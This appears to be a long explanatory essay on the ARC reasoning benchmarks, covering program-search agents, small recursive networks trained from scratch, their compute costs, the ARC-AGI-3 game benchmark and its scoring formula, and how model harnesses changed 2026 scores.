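In the made-up puzzle above, an agent might first write a program that keeps colour 2 and erases everything else. This program would reproduce the first demonstration but erase the wrong shape in the second, so the agent would know the program was wrong and try again. A program that finds the connected shapes and keeps the largest would pass both. The agent can therefore use the demonstrations to check its work without knowing the answer to the test.

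A wrong program can pass this check. For example, one that erases every isolated square would also pass both demonstrations. It happens to give the right answer here, but would fail on a test grid with two large shapes. Perhaps for this reason, Frieder's system also has a refiner agent that inspects the other agents' solutions and revises the proposed outputs.

Systems were already solving ARC puzzles by writing programs before 2026. Jeremy Berman and Eric Pang both won prizes in 2025 for systems that evolve candidate programs until one reproduces all the demonstrations. Berman's system wrote its programs in plain English, while Pang's used Python. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, Poetiq's software also has a model write code for each puzzle, run it and fix the errors. Frieder's contribution was largely to make this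 approach work with a big model on contest hardware.

The first obstacle was memory. At the usual 16 bits per weight, the model is far too big for four L4s, which have 24 gigabytes each:

16 bits: (176 × 10⁹ weights) × 16 ÷ 8 = 352 gigabytes

3 bits: (176 × 10⁹ weights) × 3 ÷ 8 = 66 gigabytes

four L4s: 4 × 24 = 96 gigabytes

Frieder combined three kinds of compression. The model is a mixture of experts, so many of its layers contain a set of smaller networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Expert pruning deletes some of these networks, ideally those that the task hardly uses. Quantization then stores each of the remaining experts' weights in 3 bits, which allows only eight possible values, compared with about 65,000 for 16 bits. Rounding this coarse would normally damage a model, so Frieder also used quantization-aware distillation, which trains the compressed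 model to match the original's predictions with the rounding already in place.

Speed was the other obstacle. Twelve hours for 240 puzzles allows three minutes per puzzle, shared among several agents. Frieder moved part of each agent's record of earlier tokens from the processors' memory to the computer's ordinary memory. The system also keeps an agent's state while its program runs, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole session afterwards. A small "drafter" model, trained on earlier sessions, predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them together, which is faster than producing them one at a time.

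In each of the two contests, one of the entries Frieder selected used weights trained with further reinforcement learning. Frieder credits the results to many such choices working together rather than to any single component.

Frieder's system scored above 85% on the semi-private puzzles at low cost, using a standard pretrained model and a long list of known techniques. Unless Chen's method turns out to be very different, the 2026 results are evidence of fast engineering inside the current paradigm. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) had judged that existing systems needed only engineering to reach the accuracy target, but that closing the efficiency gap would take new scientific ideas. Someone who accepted that judgement might have taken a cheap score above 85% as a sign of a new paradigm.

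### What the price leaves out

In use, the contest systems are now about as economical as people. Each puzzle gets 720 processor-seconds (three minutes on four L4s), and an L4 can do at most about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision:

720 seconds × (1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second) ≈ 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

A human brain does that much computation in about a minute and a half, by Carlsmith's central estimate. People take an average of 2.3 minutes on an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs.

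Pretraining changes the picture. Suppose Qwen3.8-Flash-Next learned from 36 trillion tokens, as the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B did, and uses 10 billion of its parameters for each token. (Both numbers are assumptions, for the sake of a rough total.) Pretraining then took:

6 × (10¹⁰ parameters) × (3.6 × 10¹³ tokens) ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about 100,000 times as much computation as the contest's hardware could do in the full twelve hours. It would be unfair to attribute all of it to 240 puzzles, because the same model can do many other things. But an adult test-taker also brings a lifetime of learning, which comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP by age 30 using Carlsmith's figure. On these assumptions, the person and the model have used similar amounts of total computation, and the big difference is again in data.

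Compressing a model makes it cheaper to run but adds to the total cost of training, because pruning and quantization start from a finished model and distillation requires the original as a teacher. ARC's rules allow Frieder's compressed model, though BabyLM would have disqualified it.

Some of the inherited training may have been on ARC itself. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompts didn't mention ARC or colours and gave the grids only as numbers, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the colours ARC uses. The foundation concluded that the model had probably seen a lot of ARC data in training, and that this was helping such models on both versions of the test by an unknown amount. Keeping the private puzzles secret doesn't prevent this, because they closely resemble the public ones. A model trained on thousands of similar puzzles has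 learned from far more relevant examples than the two or three demonstrations given with each new puzzle.

Priors can also come from programmers. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents AlexNot, a program with no neural network. It searches for short programs that explain the demonstrations, guided by hand-written detectors for Core Knowledge patterns. AlexNot scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle, over 5,000 times less than the 2025 contest entries. Developers can study the public puzzles, so this score is less reliable than one on private puzzles. Combined with NVARC's system, AlexNot scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard.

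AlexNot has no pretraining cost, so its low price is closer to its full cost than Frieder's is. But part of each solution was already in the detectors, which would count against it as priors under Chollet's formula. The approach also scores far below 85%. In 2026, a 76-million-parameter neural network trained from scratch scored somewhat higher, with 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

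## Small networks trained from scratch on ARC puzzles

Some researchers attempt ARC without a pretrained model. They either train a small network from random weights on little besides ARC-style puzzles or use no neural network at all. Their scores are much lower than those of the best pretrained systems. But these results are the closest ARC comes to a test of a different paradigm, because the scores can't come from pretraining on internet data and the total compute used is often small enough to calculate.

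### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) made this approach famous. Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, an AI company in Singapore, published it in June 2025. The model had 27 million parameters, and the team reported a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles, higher than many commercial language models scored.

Wang's team took inspiration from the brain, which processes information at several speeds. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* describes how the model works:

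1. The network receives an input grid and an identifier for the puzzle.
2. A fast module, L, and a slow module, H, take turns updating a shared internal state. L should handle the details and H the planning.
3. From that state, the network produces a complete output grid and a score for whether to stop.
4. If the score favours continuing, the network begins another round from its latest result. ARC Prize calls this the outer loop.

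HRM never receives a puzzle's demonstrations and test grid together, as a person would. During training, it gets one demonstration input at a time, along with the puzzle's identifier, and learns to produce the matching output. Each identifier has its own list of adjustable numbers, called an embedding, where training has to store something about the puzzle's rule. In the made-up puzzle from the previous section, HRM would learn that grids with this identifier lose every shape except the largest. At the test, it gets the new grid with the same identifier. A trained HRM can't attempt a puzzle with a new identifier until someone trains it on that puzzle's demonstrations.

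HRM trained on 960 puzzles: 400 from ARC-AGI-1's training set, 160 from a related collection called ConceptARC, and the 400 evaluation puzzles. As ARC's rules allow, it trained on the evaluation puzzles' demonstrations, but not their test answers.

The team also augmented the training data with altered copies, rotating and flipping the grids and swapping colours to produce up to 1,000 versions of each puzzle. Turning every grid in the made-up puzzle upside down, for example, leaves its rule unchanged. During testing, HRM answers many versions of a puzzle, undoes the alterations and submits the most common answers.

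### What the hierarchy contributed

ARC Prize first ran HRM on puzzles that HRM's developers had never seen. It scored 32% on 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, at $1.48 per puzzle, and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize didn't consider meaningful progress. The cost is high for a small network because each run includes training the model. The drop from 41% on the public set to 32% is fairly large, but the two sets differ in difficulty. ARC Prize would have expected a score of about 10% or less from a model that had only fitted the public set.

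Konstantin Schürholt, a researcher at the AI company Ndea, then led an ablation, a set of experiments that remove or change one part of a system at a time:

| Change to HRM | Effect on the public ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|
| An ordinary transformer of the same size in place of H and L | about 5 points lower, or less |
| One round of refinement in the outer loop, compared with none | 13 points higher |
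| Eight passes through the outer loop, compared with one | about twice as high |
| Training on the 400 evaluation puzzles alone | 31%, down from 41% |
| 300 altered versions of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | almost no change |
| 30 altered versions | within 4% of the best |

The hierarchy that gave the model its name added very little. Some of the remaining difference between HRM and the replacement transformer may be due to the transformer's lack of tuning and HRM's greater computation for the same number of parameters. In a Sudoku test described by MIT's Poggio Lab, eight identical layers applied repeatedly also did about as well as HRM's two modules of four layers each.

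The outer loop mattered much more, but mainly during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes but tested with only one scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one pass. Extra passes at test time improved the score less. These results don't fit the popular view that a small network reasons its way to an answer.

ARC Prize concludes that most of HRM's performance comes from "memorizing solutions" to the evaluation puzzles. That phrase is a little misleading, since the test answers were hidden and the network could only fit rules to the demonstrations. Learning across puzzles could also explain the result, because the network in ARC Prize's experiment still trained on all 400 evaluation puzzles together and could have learned something from one that helped with another. ARC Prize guessed that training on each puzzle separately would give a score of about 21%, but didn't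 have time to try it.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and the paper won ARC Prize's top paper award for 2025.

TRM works with the question *x*, its current answer *y* and a set of working notes *z*, all in the form of lists of numbers. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) gives the two update rules, which in simpler notation are:

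*z* ← *f*(*z*, *y* + *x*), several times

*y* ← *f*(*y*, *z*), once

The network *f* updates the notes using the question and the current answer, then revises the answer using the notes. TRM repeats this for up to 16 improvement steps. In the made-up puzzle, an early answer might keep both the 4s and the stray 3, and a later revision might erase the 3. Training compares the answer with the correct grid after every step.

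HRM used separate networks for its two kinds of update, while TRM uses the same one for both. Reusing a shallow network makes it behave like a deep one. If TRM updates its notes four times before each revision, each step takes five passes through two layers, so 16 steps amount to 160 layers of processing with only two layers of weights.

TRM's count of 7 million parameters excludes the embeddings that it, like HRM, learns for each puzzle identifier. TRM scores zero if the identifier is blank or random. With 960 puzzles in up to 1,000 versions each, there are almost a million identifiers, so even 100 numbers for each would add nearly 100 million weights. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Mithil Vakde, whose own model is described below, objects that these embeddings make TRM more like a lookup table, and that its developers should have called it a model with 7 million *active* weights.

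TRM also trains on far more examples than its small set of puzzles suggests. McGovern (2025), in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, puts its training at about 750,000 steps of 768 examples, or 576 million examples. A thousand puzzles with three demonstrations each contain about 3,000 originals, so the network trains on altered versions of each original almost 200,000 times. ELC-BERT, the 2023 BabyLM winner, also trained on a small dataset many times over.

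McGovern calculated that the hardware in the 2025 Kaggle contest could do only about 1/32 of that training, and so trained a TRM on public puzzles in advance and only fine-tuned it during the contest. The model scored about 10% on ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation puzzles and, after fine-tuning, 6.67% on the semi-private ones. NVARC, the pretrained system that won that year, also included parts based on TRM.

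Later versions have improved on TRM through changes to its design and through more training and data. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) changed the design but kept the same data and length of training. The new model passed TRM's best ARC-AGI-1 score about halfway through training and finished at 50.0%. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored 8.3%, half a point better than TRM. A related model called URM, with twice as many blocks of layers and twice as much training, reached 53.8% on ARC-AGI-1 and 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2. In Trelis' *Tiny Recursive Model Trained on Concept ARC ARC AGI II Training*, TRM itself scored about 15% on ARC-AGI-2 after twice the usual training and with added data from RE-ARC, a program that generates new examples of the original training puzzles. On the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, more training and data helped far more than a better design did, which is much the same way large language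 models have improved.

### CompressARC: the shortest description of one puzzle

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, needs the least data of any of these methods. It trains a new 76,000-parameter network for every puzzle, using only that puzzle's grids. It scored 20% on ARC-AGI-1's evaluation set and 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

The method relies on the principle of minimum description length, by which the best explanation of some data is the one that gives the shortest complete description of it:

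total length = length of the rule + length of the corrections where the rule is wrong

In the made-up puzzle, the two demonstration outputs together have 32 squares. Ten colours are possible, so each square takes 3.3 bits and writing them all out takes about 106 bits. Suppose that, given the inputs, "keep colour 2" takes 20 bits to write down and "keep the largest shape" takes 30. The colour rule gets five squares of the second demonstration wrong. Each correction takes 4 bits for the position and 3.3 for the colour, so the total is about 57 bits. The shape rule needs no corrections, so its total is 30 bits, which makes it the shorter description even though the rule itself is longer.

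CompressARC trains a network to turn a compact code into grids, instead of writing rules in words or trying out programs one by one. The loss adds up the information in the code, the complexity of the network and the errors in the grids. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, adjusts the code and the network in small steps to reduce this total. The network also fills in the missing output, which is its answer. A separate rule for the test grid would increase the total, so training favours a rule that also works for the demonstrations.

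The developers also built some knowledge of grids into the network. Its core processes recoloured and flipped copies of a puzzle in the same way, which has much the same effect as augmentation.

Chollet and colleagues report that CompressARC takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on one RTX 4070, a gaming graphics card. At that rate, 400 puzzles take over five days. CompressARC also starts from scratch on each puzzle, so unlike a person, it doesn't improve from one puzzle to the next.

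### 44% for 67 cents

Vakde tested how far an ordinary transformer could get with little data. The model has eight layers and no recursion or outer loop. Vakde trained it from scratch on ARC and ConceptARC puzzles, including the demonstrations from the puzzles it would be tested on. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles and 7% on ARC-AGI-2's. The ARC-AGI-1 run took an hour and a half on one RTX 5090, another gaming card. Renting the card for that long cost 67 cents, which covered both training and answering all 400 puzzles.

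An RTX 5090 can do roughly 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, which gives an upper limit for the whole run:

5,400 seconds × (2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second) ≈ 10¹⁸ FLOP

A brain does that much computation in about 18 minutes, by Carlsmith's central estimate. The same amount is about one two-millionth of the computation estimated earlier for pretraining the general-purpose language model in Frieder's system.

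Vakde's own ablations are as informative as the score:

| Version of the model | ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|
| Full model | 44% |
| Trained to predict the input grids as well as the outputs | about 40% |
| Without an embedding for each puzzle | 24% |
| With positions along a line instead of in a grid | 24% |
| Trained on each puzzle separately | 20% |

Positions matter because a transformer normally receives a grid as one long row of squares. In a grid four squares wide, the square directly below another comes four places later, but in a grid 30 squares wide it comes 30 places later. Vakde encoded positions in three dimensions, so "directly below" is represented the same way whatever the grid's width. This small piece of built-in knowledge about space raised the score by 20 points.

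The last row shows an experiment close to one that ARC Prize didn't have time to run. Vakde's transformer scored 20% when trained on one puzzle at a time. CompressARC, a very different network, got the same score, and ARC Prize had guessed about the same for HRM. Training Vakde's transformer on all the puzzles together more than doubled its score, which counts against the view that these networks only fit each puzzle's own demonstrations.

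The strongest objection that other researchers raised to an earlier version of the model was that a person can solve one ARC puzzle without having practised on 399 others from the same test. Vakde accepts that this criticism has some force. Another objection was that the model had trained on the test. Vakde replies that it never saw the test answers, and that every test-taker gets the test inputs.

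Chollet and colleagues at ARC Prize call refinement loops the defining theme of ARC research in 2025. Vakde considers this premature, because a transformer without loops did as well as TRM. ARC Prize's ablation shows that the outer loop helps within HRM. The two results are compatible if the benefit comes from more computation for each answer, since loops provide that and so does going from four layers to eight, as Vakde did.

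Vakde has also had to revise an explanation. *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI* describes an earlier model with 28 million parameters that scored 27.5% for $2. Vakde credited much of that model's efficiency to predicting the input grids as well as the outputs, but warned that this still needed testing. The newer model does slightly better without predicting the inputs.

Several runs of Vakde's model together solved 55% of the puzzles, and Vakde expects that ordinary transformers can reach 65% without more training data. If so, standard engineering can still raise ARC-AGI-1 scores considerably, even for models trained from scratch, and a score of 60% from such a model wouldn't be a sign of anything new.

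### AlexNot: a search with no neural network

AlexNot, the symbolic program searcher from the previous section, also searches for short descriptions. It uses an evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters candidate programs and keeps the better ones. It scores each program on its errors and complexity, much as CompressARC scores a network. It also keeps many programs that fit the demonstrations reasonably well, to compare several possible answers. People can read every program it finds, unlike TRM's weights.

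Case and Danger report that AlexNot uses about 30 seconds of CPU time per puzzle and attempts all 240 contest puzzles in under five minutes on Kaggle's hardware. It solved 16 of the 120 puzzles in the public evaluation set.

AlexNot may be better evidence about ARC than about a coming paradigm. Good hand-written detectors and a search for short programs are enough to solve an eighth of the puzzles with almost no compute. A harder domain would presumably need more detectors.

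### The larger networks of 2026

The model with 76 million parameters has the best of these ARC-AGI-2 scores, 35.69% on the public leaderboard. Faisal's article on the 2026 contest gives only the model's score, its size and that it was trained from scratch. The leaderboard uses unpublished puzzles, so the score is more trustworthy than TRM's or AlexNot's. The model has about a fiftieth as many parameters as NVARC's.

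The model's training data matters more than its size, and "trained from scratch" could describe training on either human-made or artificial puzzles. If it trained on about a thousand human-made puzzles and altered copies of them, it scored more than four times as high as TRM did with similar data, which would be the most interesting result on ARC so far. If it trained on millions of artificial puzzles, it would be closer to a smaller NVARC.

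Other recent models show how broadly that phrase can be applied. *BDH-CQ* (2026) describes a 150-million-parameter network that scored 29.5% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles. It takes only 0.85 seconds a puzzle on an H200, a data-centre processor, because it learns from the demonstrations in its input and needs no further training. But it had already trained on a mixture of private examples, public puzzles and large artificial collections. A language model helped to write the puzzles in one of these collections, ARC-Heavy, so the network may have picked up some of that pretrained model's knowledge, as BabyLM entries trained on GPT-4's stories may have done.

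VARC treats each puzzle as an image to transform into another image, and it scored 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1. Its training data went beyond the 400 puzzles cited in *Solving ARC with a Vision Transformer* (2025), a blog post that praises the score. According to *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026), the original VARC also used RE-ARC, which can generate any number of extra examples for those puzzles.

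*arc tiny transformer models*, a model release on Hugging Face, reports that a 50-million-parameter transformer trained on 3 billion tokens scored 9% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles when it gave one direct answer to each. It scored 47.75% with test-time training on each puzzle's demonstrations and a final answer chosen from its answers to 128 altered versions of the puzzle. By the 6-FLOP rule, the initial training took about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a little less than BabyLM's larger GPT-BERT baseline. So a small network with modest training on puzzles can solve few new ones directly, and most of the score comes from test-time training and choosing among many answers.

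| System | Parameters | Training data | Cost | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Test puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million, plus identifiers | 960 puzzles for ARC-AGI-1, up to 1,000 versions of each | $1.48 to $1.68 a puzzle, with training | 32% | 2% | semi-private |
| TRM | 7 million, plus identifiers | about 1,000 puzzles, with altered versions | training takes 32 times the 2025 contest's computing allowance | 45% | 8% | public evaluation |
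| CompressARC | 76,000 | the grids of one puzzle | 20 minutes a puzzle on a gaming card | 20% | 4% | public evaluation |
| Vakde's transformer | eight layers (an earlier four-layer model had 28 million) | about 1,000 puzzles, with altered versions | $0.67 for all 400 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, with training | 44% | 7% | public evaluation |
| BDH-CQ | 150 million | private, public and artificial puzzles | 0.85 seconds a puzzle on an H200, without training | 29.5% | – | public evaluation |
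| 2026 contest model | 76 million | – | at most about $0.20 a puzzle, without earlier training | – | 35.69% | semi-private |
| AlexNot | none | none, but hand-written detectors | $0.000035 a puzzle | – | 13.33% | public evaluation |

The table makes HRM look worse than it should because HRM's scores come from unseen puzzles and most of the other scores don't. On the public set, HRM scored only about 4 points below TRM.

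### Attempts outside ARC

HRM and TRM also do well on Sudoku and mazes after training on about 1,000 examples. These puzzles have fixed rules and a single right answer, so success on them is weak evidence of ability on open-ended problems. The scores of TRM, CompressARC and Vakde's transformer fell by about 80% or more from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2, even though both use the same kind of grids. The pretrained systems of early 2025 failed in the same way, so this weakness isn't specific to small networks. But the small networks' efficiency on the easier puzzles was a poor predictor of their performance on slightly harder ones.

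The identifiers are a more basic obstacle, because an assistant built like HRM would need training before it could answer each new kind of question. HRM's developers told ARC Prize that they had tried replacing the identifiers by showing the network a puzzle's demonstrations together with the test grid. That worked well with larger collections of ARC-like puzzles, but with the small amount of data in ARC itself, the version with identifiers did much better, even though it can't take on a new puzzle without retraining. ARC Prize also suspects that HRM's approach won't generalise, because the network produces answers directly and doesn't produce a rule that could be applied elsewhere.

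Attempts to use recursion for language have had mixed results. The recursive transformers trained on BabyLM's text beat standard models by less than a point and needed a lot of computation. Sapient has since trained HRM-Text, a language model with 1.15 billion parameters, from scratch for a reported $1,500. It scored 60.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 84.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Those scores are high for the price, but how strong they are as evidence for the architecture depends on whether a larger model wrote any of the training text, and on how well an ordinary transformer would do with the same text and computation.

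AlexNot has the clearest success outside puzzles. Case and Danger adapted it to look for differential equations, which describe how quantities change over time. Their version, AlexNot-ODE, recovered known equations from physics, the life sciences and business when given sparse, noisy measurements. Scientists in many fields have few measurements, so a method that uses little compute and returns a readable equation could be useful. However, people had already found these equations, and the method's search for short descriptions is well suited to short formulas. Case and Danger offer only a design sketch for ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to explore a game before it can work out the rules.

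## ARC-AGI-3: counting actions against human players

Each task in ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, is a small video game. Earlier ARC puzzles came with demonstrations of their rule, but here the player gets none and has to find out by experiment what the controls do, what the objects are and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many moves the player takes compared with people who were also new to the game.

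### Games without instructions

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. A player has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo and a click on any square. Nothing changes until the player acts, so a player can think for an hour between moves without penalty. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark, the official prompt contains little more than the required reply format and "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

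*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ls20, a public game whose rules the player has to discover. The player carries a symbol through a maze to a goal, and the symbol must match a target. Touching certain markers rotates the symbol or changes its colour. Moving uses up energy, and each refuelling station works only once.

ARC Prize set up its own game studio, which made 135 games: 25 public, 55 semi-private for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private for the contest. Each has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. As with the puzzles, the designers assumed only Core Knowledge, so they ruled out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also wanted every game to be new, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate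 solutions.

The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics, so a score on the public games is a poor predictor of a score on the private ones.

### The human players

ARC Prize tested nearly 500 members of the public in San Francisco. Participants earned at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. About ten people tried each game once, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

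As with the puzzles, the human score of 100% therefore doesn't describe a typical person. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports success rates that varied widely between games. All ten players finished r11l, but only two of twelve finished sp80. The figures for the 25 public games add up to 145 successes in 342 attempts, or 42%.

### The scoring formula

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. For each level the agent completes:

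level score = (human actions ÷ agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

Suppose the human figure for a level is 10 actions. An agent that takes 20 actions scores (10 ÷ 20)² = 25%, and one that takes 100 actions scores (10 ÷ 100)² = 1%. Without the square, they would score 50% and 10%, which ARC Prize thought too generous to agents that try everything. In an official test, the second agent wouldn't finish the level, because ARC Prize stops agents at five times the human figure, here 50 actions, to save money.

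(The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 132%. The paper's text gives 115%, and so does the formula in Banwait (2026), *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, a paper on a contest entry.)

Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the weights are 1 to 6, which add up to 21:

game score = (1 × *S*₁ + 2 × *S*₂ + … + 6 × *S*₆) ÷ 21

Suppose an agent matches the human figure on levels 1 and 2, takes twice as many actions on level 3, takes half as many on level 4, and never finishes level 5. Level 4 would score 400% but for the limit. The game score is:

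(1 × 100% + 2 × 100% + 3 × 25% + 4 × 115%) ÷ 21 ≈ 40%

A second limit stops an agent from making up for missing levels by using very few actions on the others. This agent completed levels with a total weight of 10 out of 21, so it could not have scored more than 48% for the game. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

Only moves sent to the game count as actions. An agent can reason at any length, write a simulator and try thousands of moves inside it without lowering its score. RHAE measures how much experience of a new game an agent needs, a kind of data efficiency, but not how much computation it uses.

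### Second-best player or median player

At launch, the human baseline for each level was the second-lowest number of actions among the people tested. In April, ARC Prize changed it to the median because it had found at least one level where an early choice, made before the player could know better, ruled out the shortest solution. Under the stricter baseline, one unlucky guess could dominate the score for that level, so the benchmark was partly measuring luck.

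The median covers only people who completed the level. If their number is even, ARC Prize takes the slower of the two middle players. Where only two or three people finished, the median player is also the second-best, so the change made no difference. This applies to the final levels of at least five of the public games.

ARC Prize also raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%. Under the old limit, a player who used far fewer actions than the human figure on five of six levels, but twice as many on level 3, would have scored 89%. The same player now scores 100%. A perfect score therefore no longer requires an agent to match the median player on every level, although ARC Prize still describes it that way.

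ARC Prize put the combined effect of the changes at about half a percentage point. That seems low for a system that finishes most levels. If the second-best player took 10 actions on a level and the median player took 15, the score for an agent that took 15 would rise from 44% to 100% on that level.

### From below 1% to 100%

ARC Prize tests models with two harnesses. A harness is the software that feeds a model observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The standard harness is the same for every model, and the other uses memory features designed by the model's developer.

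| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Faisal's December standings list GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Fable 5.2 as the leader with the standard harness. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached about 30% on its own between July and September, according to NVIDIA (2026).

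ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for $26,098 at its maximum reasoning effort and 35.2% for $49,791 with reasoning turned off. It is surprising that more reasoning lowered the cost, but presumably a model that understands a game needs fewer turns to finish it. With OpenAI's own features, reasoning effort had little effect on the score, which was between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, for between $17,000 and $24,000.

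### What the harness changes

When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, OpenAI's staff were puzzled, because the same model had finished a Pokémon game. They looked through its attempts and found two causes of the low score in the official harness, which they explain in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

First, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its earlier moves and the short notes it had written with them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work the game out again each turn. Second, when the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. A frame has 4,096 squares, so at one character per square the model could see about 40 frames at most.

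OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises older material. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

ARC Prize used a plain harness to compare companies on equal terms and to avoid measuring the ingenuity of whoever wrote the harness. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but stayed at 0% on another. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that harnesses built for particular games don't measure progress towards general intelligence.

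That argument is good against Duke's harness but much weaker against OpenAI's two settings, which contain no advice about games and which OpenAI uses in its ordinary products. Human testers remember their plan from one move to the next, so the score with the provider's features is probably the fairer comparison with people. The standard score also depends on how well a model writes notes to itself. ARC Prize has reported both scores since September.

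### Writing the rules as a program

Schema is a more elaborate harness, from a team at the company Impossible Research and two universities. It works in four steps:

1. The model writes a program that predicts the next frame from the current frame and an action.
2. The harness runs the program on every move made so far and lists the predictions that were wrong, so that the model can correct the program.
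3. The model searches inside the program for a series of moves that reaches some goal. This uses up no actions in the real game.
4. The harness plays the planned moves one at a time and stops as soon as a prediction fails.

In ls20, for instance, a program might predict that the carried symbol will stay orange after a move. If the symbol turns blue instead, the harness stops, and the model has evidence of a marker that changes the symbol's colour.

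Zeng and colleagues tested the same models on the public games in different harnesses. In ARC Prize's basic harness, the models scored between 1.2% and 20.2%. A coding harness is the developer's own programming tool, such as Claude Code, which lets the model keep files and run programs.

| Model | Coding harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
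| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |

Fable 5 with Schema finished all 183 levels using 57% of the total actions human players took. The team then removed parts of the harness and ran Opus 4.8 on the ten longest games. The full version scored 72.9%. It scored 62.3% without the check against past moves, 59.2% without the search, and 58.8% with the rules written in prose instead of code. Letting plans continue after a failed prediction lowered the score the most, to 52.4%. In one ls20 level, the model assumed that refuelling stations could be used twice, made 42 more moves after the first sign that something was wrong, and ran out of energy.

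Schema's public scores warrant some caution. Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported 99% at the July launch, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by combining results from two models. When Opus 4.8 scored below 80 on a game, they reran the game with the stronger Fable 5 and kept the better result. The September figure of 99.2% uses Fable 5 alone, but it still covers public games, which harness builders can study. ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

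Other harnesses have since got similar results. NVIDIA's raised Claude Opus 5's score from about 30% to 100%, and the agent in *Memento 3* (2026) finished the public games in 7,518 actions, compared with a human baseline of 17,135. Memory and code alone don't guarantee a high score. OpenClaw had both, but ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists it at 5.2%, at a cost of $2,912.

The best evidence that Schema is useful beyond these games comes from other benchmarks. On DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort won all 21 public games with Schema and 19 without it. At medium effort, it won 19 with Schema and 11 without. In MazeBench, a world of 256 rooms containing 100 gems, the agent collected 33 gems in about 28,000 actions. The top 50 human players collected a median of 29 gems and took an average of about 66,000 actions.

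### Fewer moves than the median player

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected people to remain more efficient than AI in their use of actions. It thought that even when an AI system solved a game, the system would need to explore much more than a person would.

GPT-6 Astra's results contradicted that expectation within six months. At maximum effort, with OpenAI's own memory features, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize reports that the expectation still holds for brute-force methods, but that leading models tend either to understand a game or not, and that they play about as efficiently as people once they understand it.

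Astra's notes give some idea of how. It developed a shorthand for each game's positions, rules and plans. One plan was to lengthen one coloured mechanism, then retract a second, then shorten the first. In a separate test with a harness that could run code, Astra wrote its own maze solver, then added modules for combat and for moving guards. Schema's builders had designed a harness to make models work this way, and Astra did much of it unprompted. *ARC-AGI-3* had predicted something similar in April: that the best ideas from harnesses would end up inside the companies' own products.

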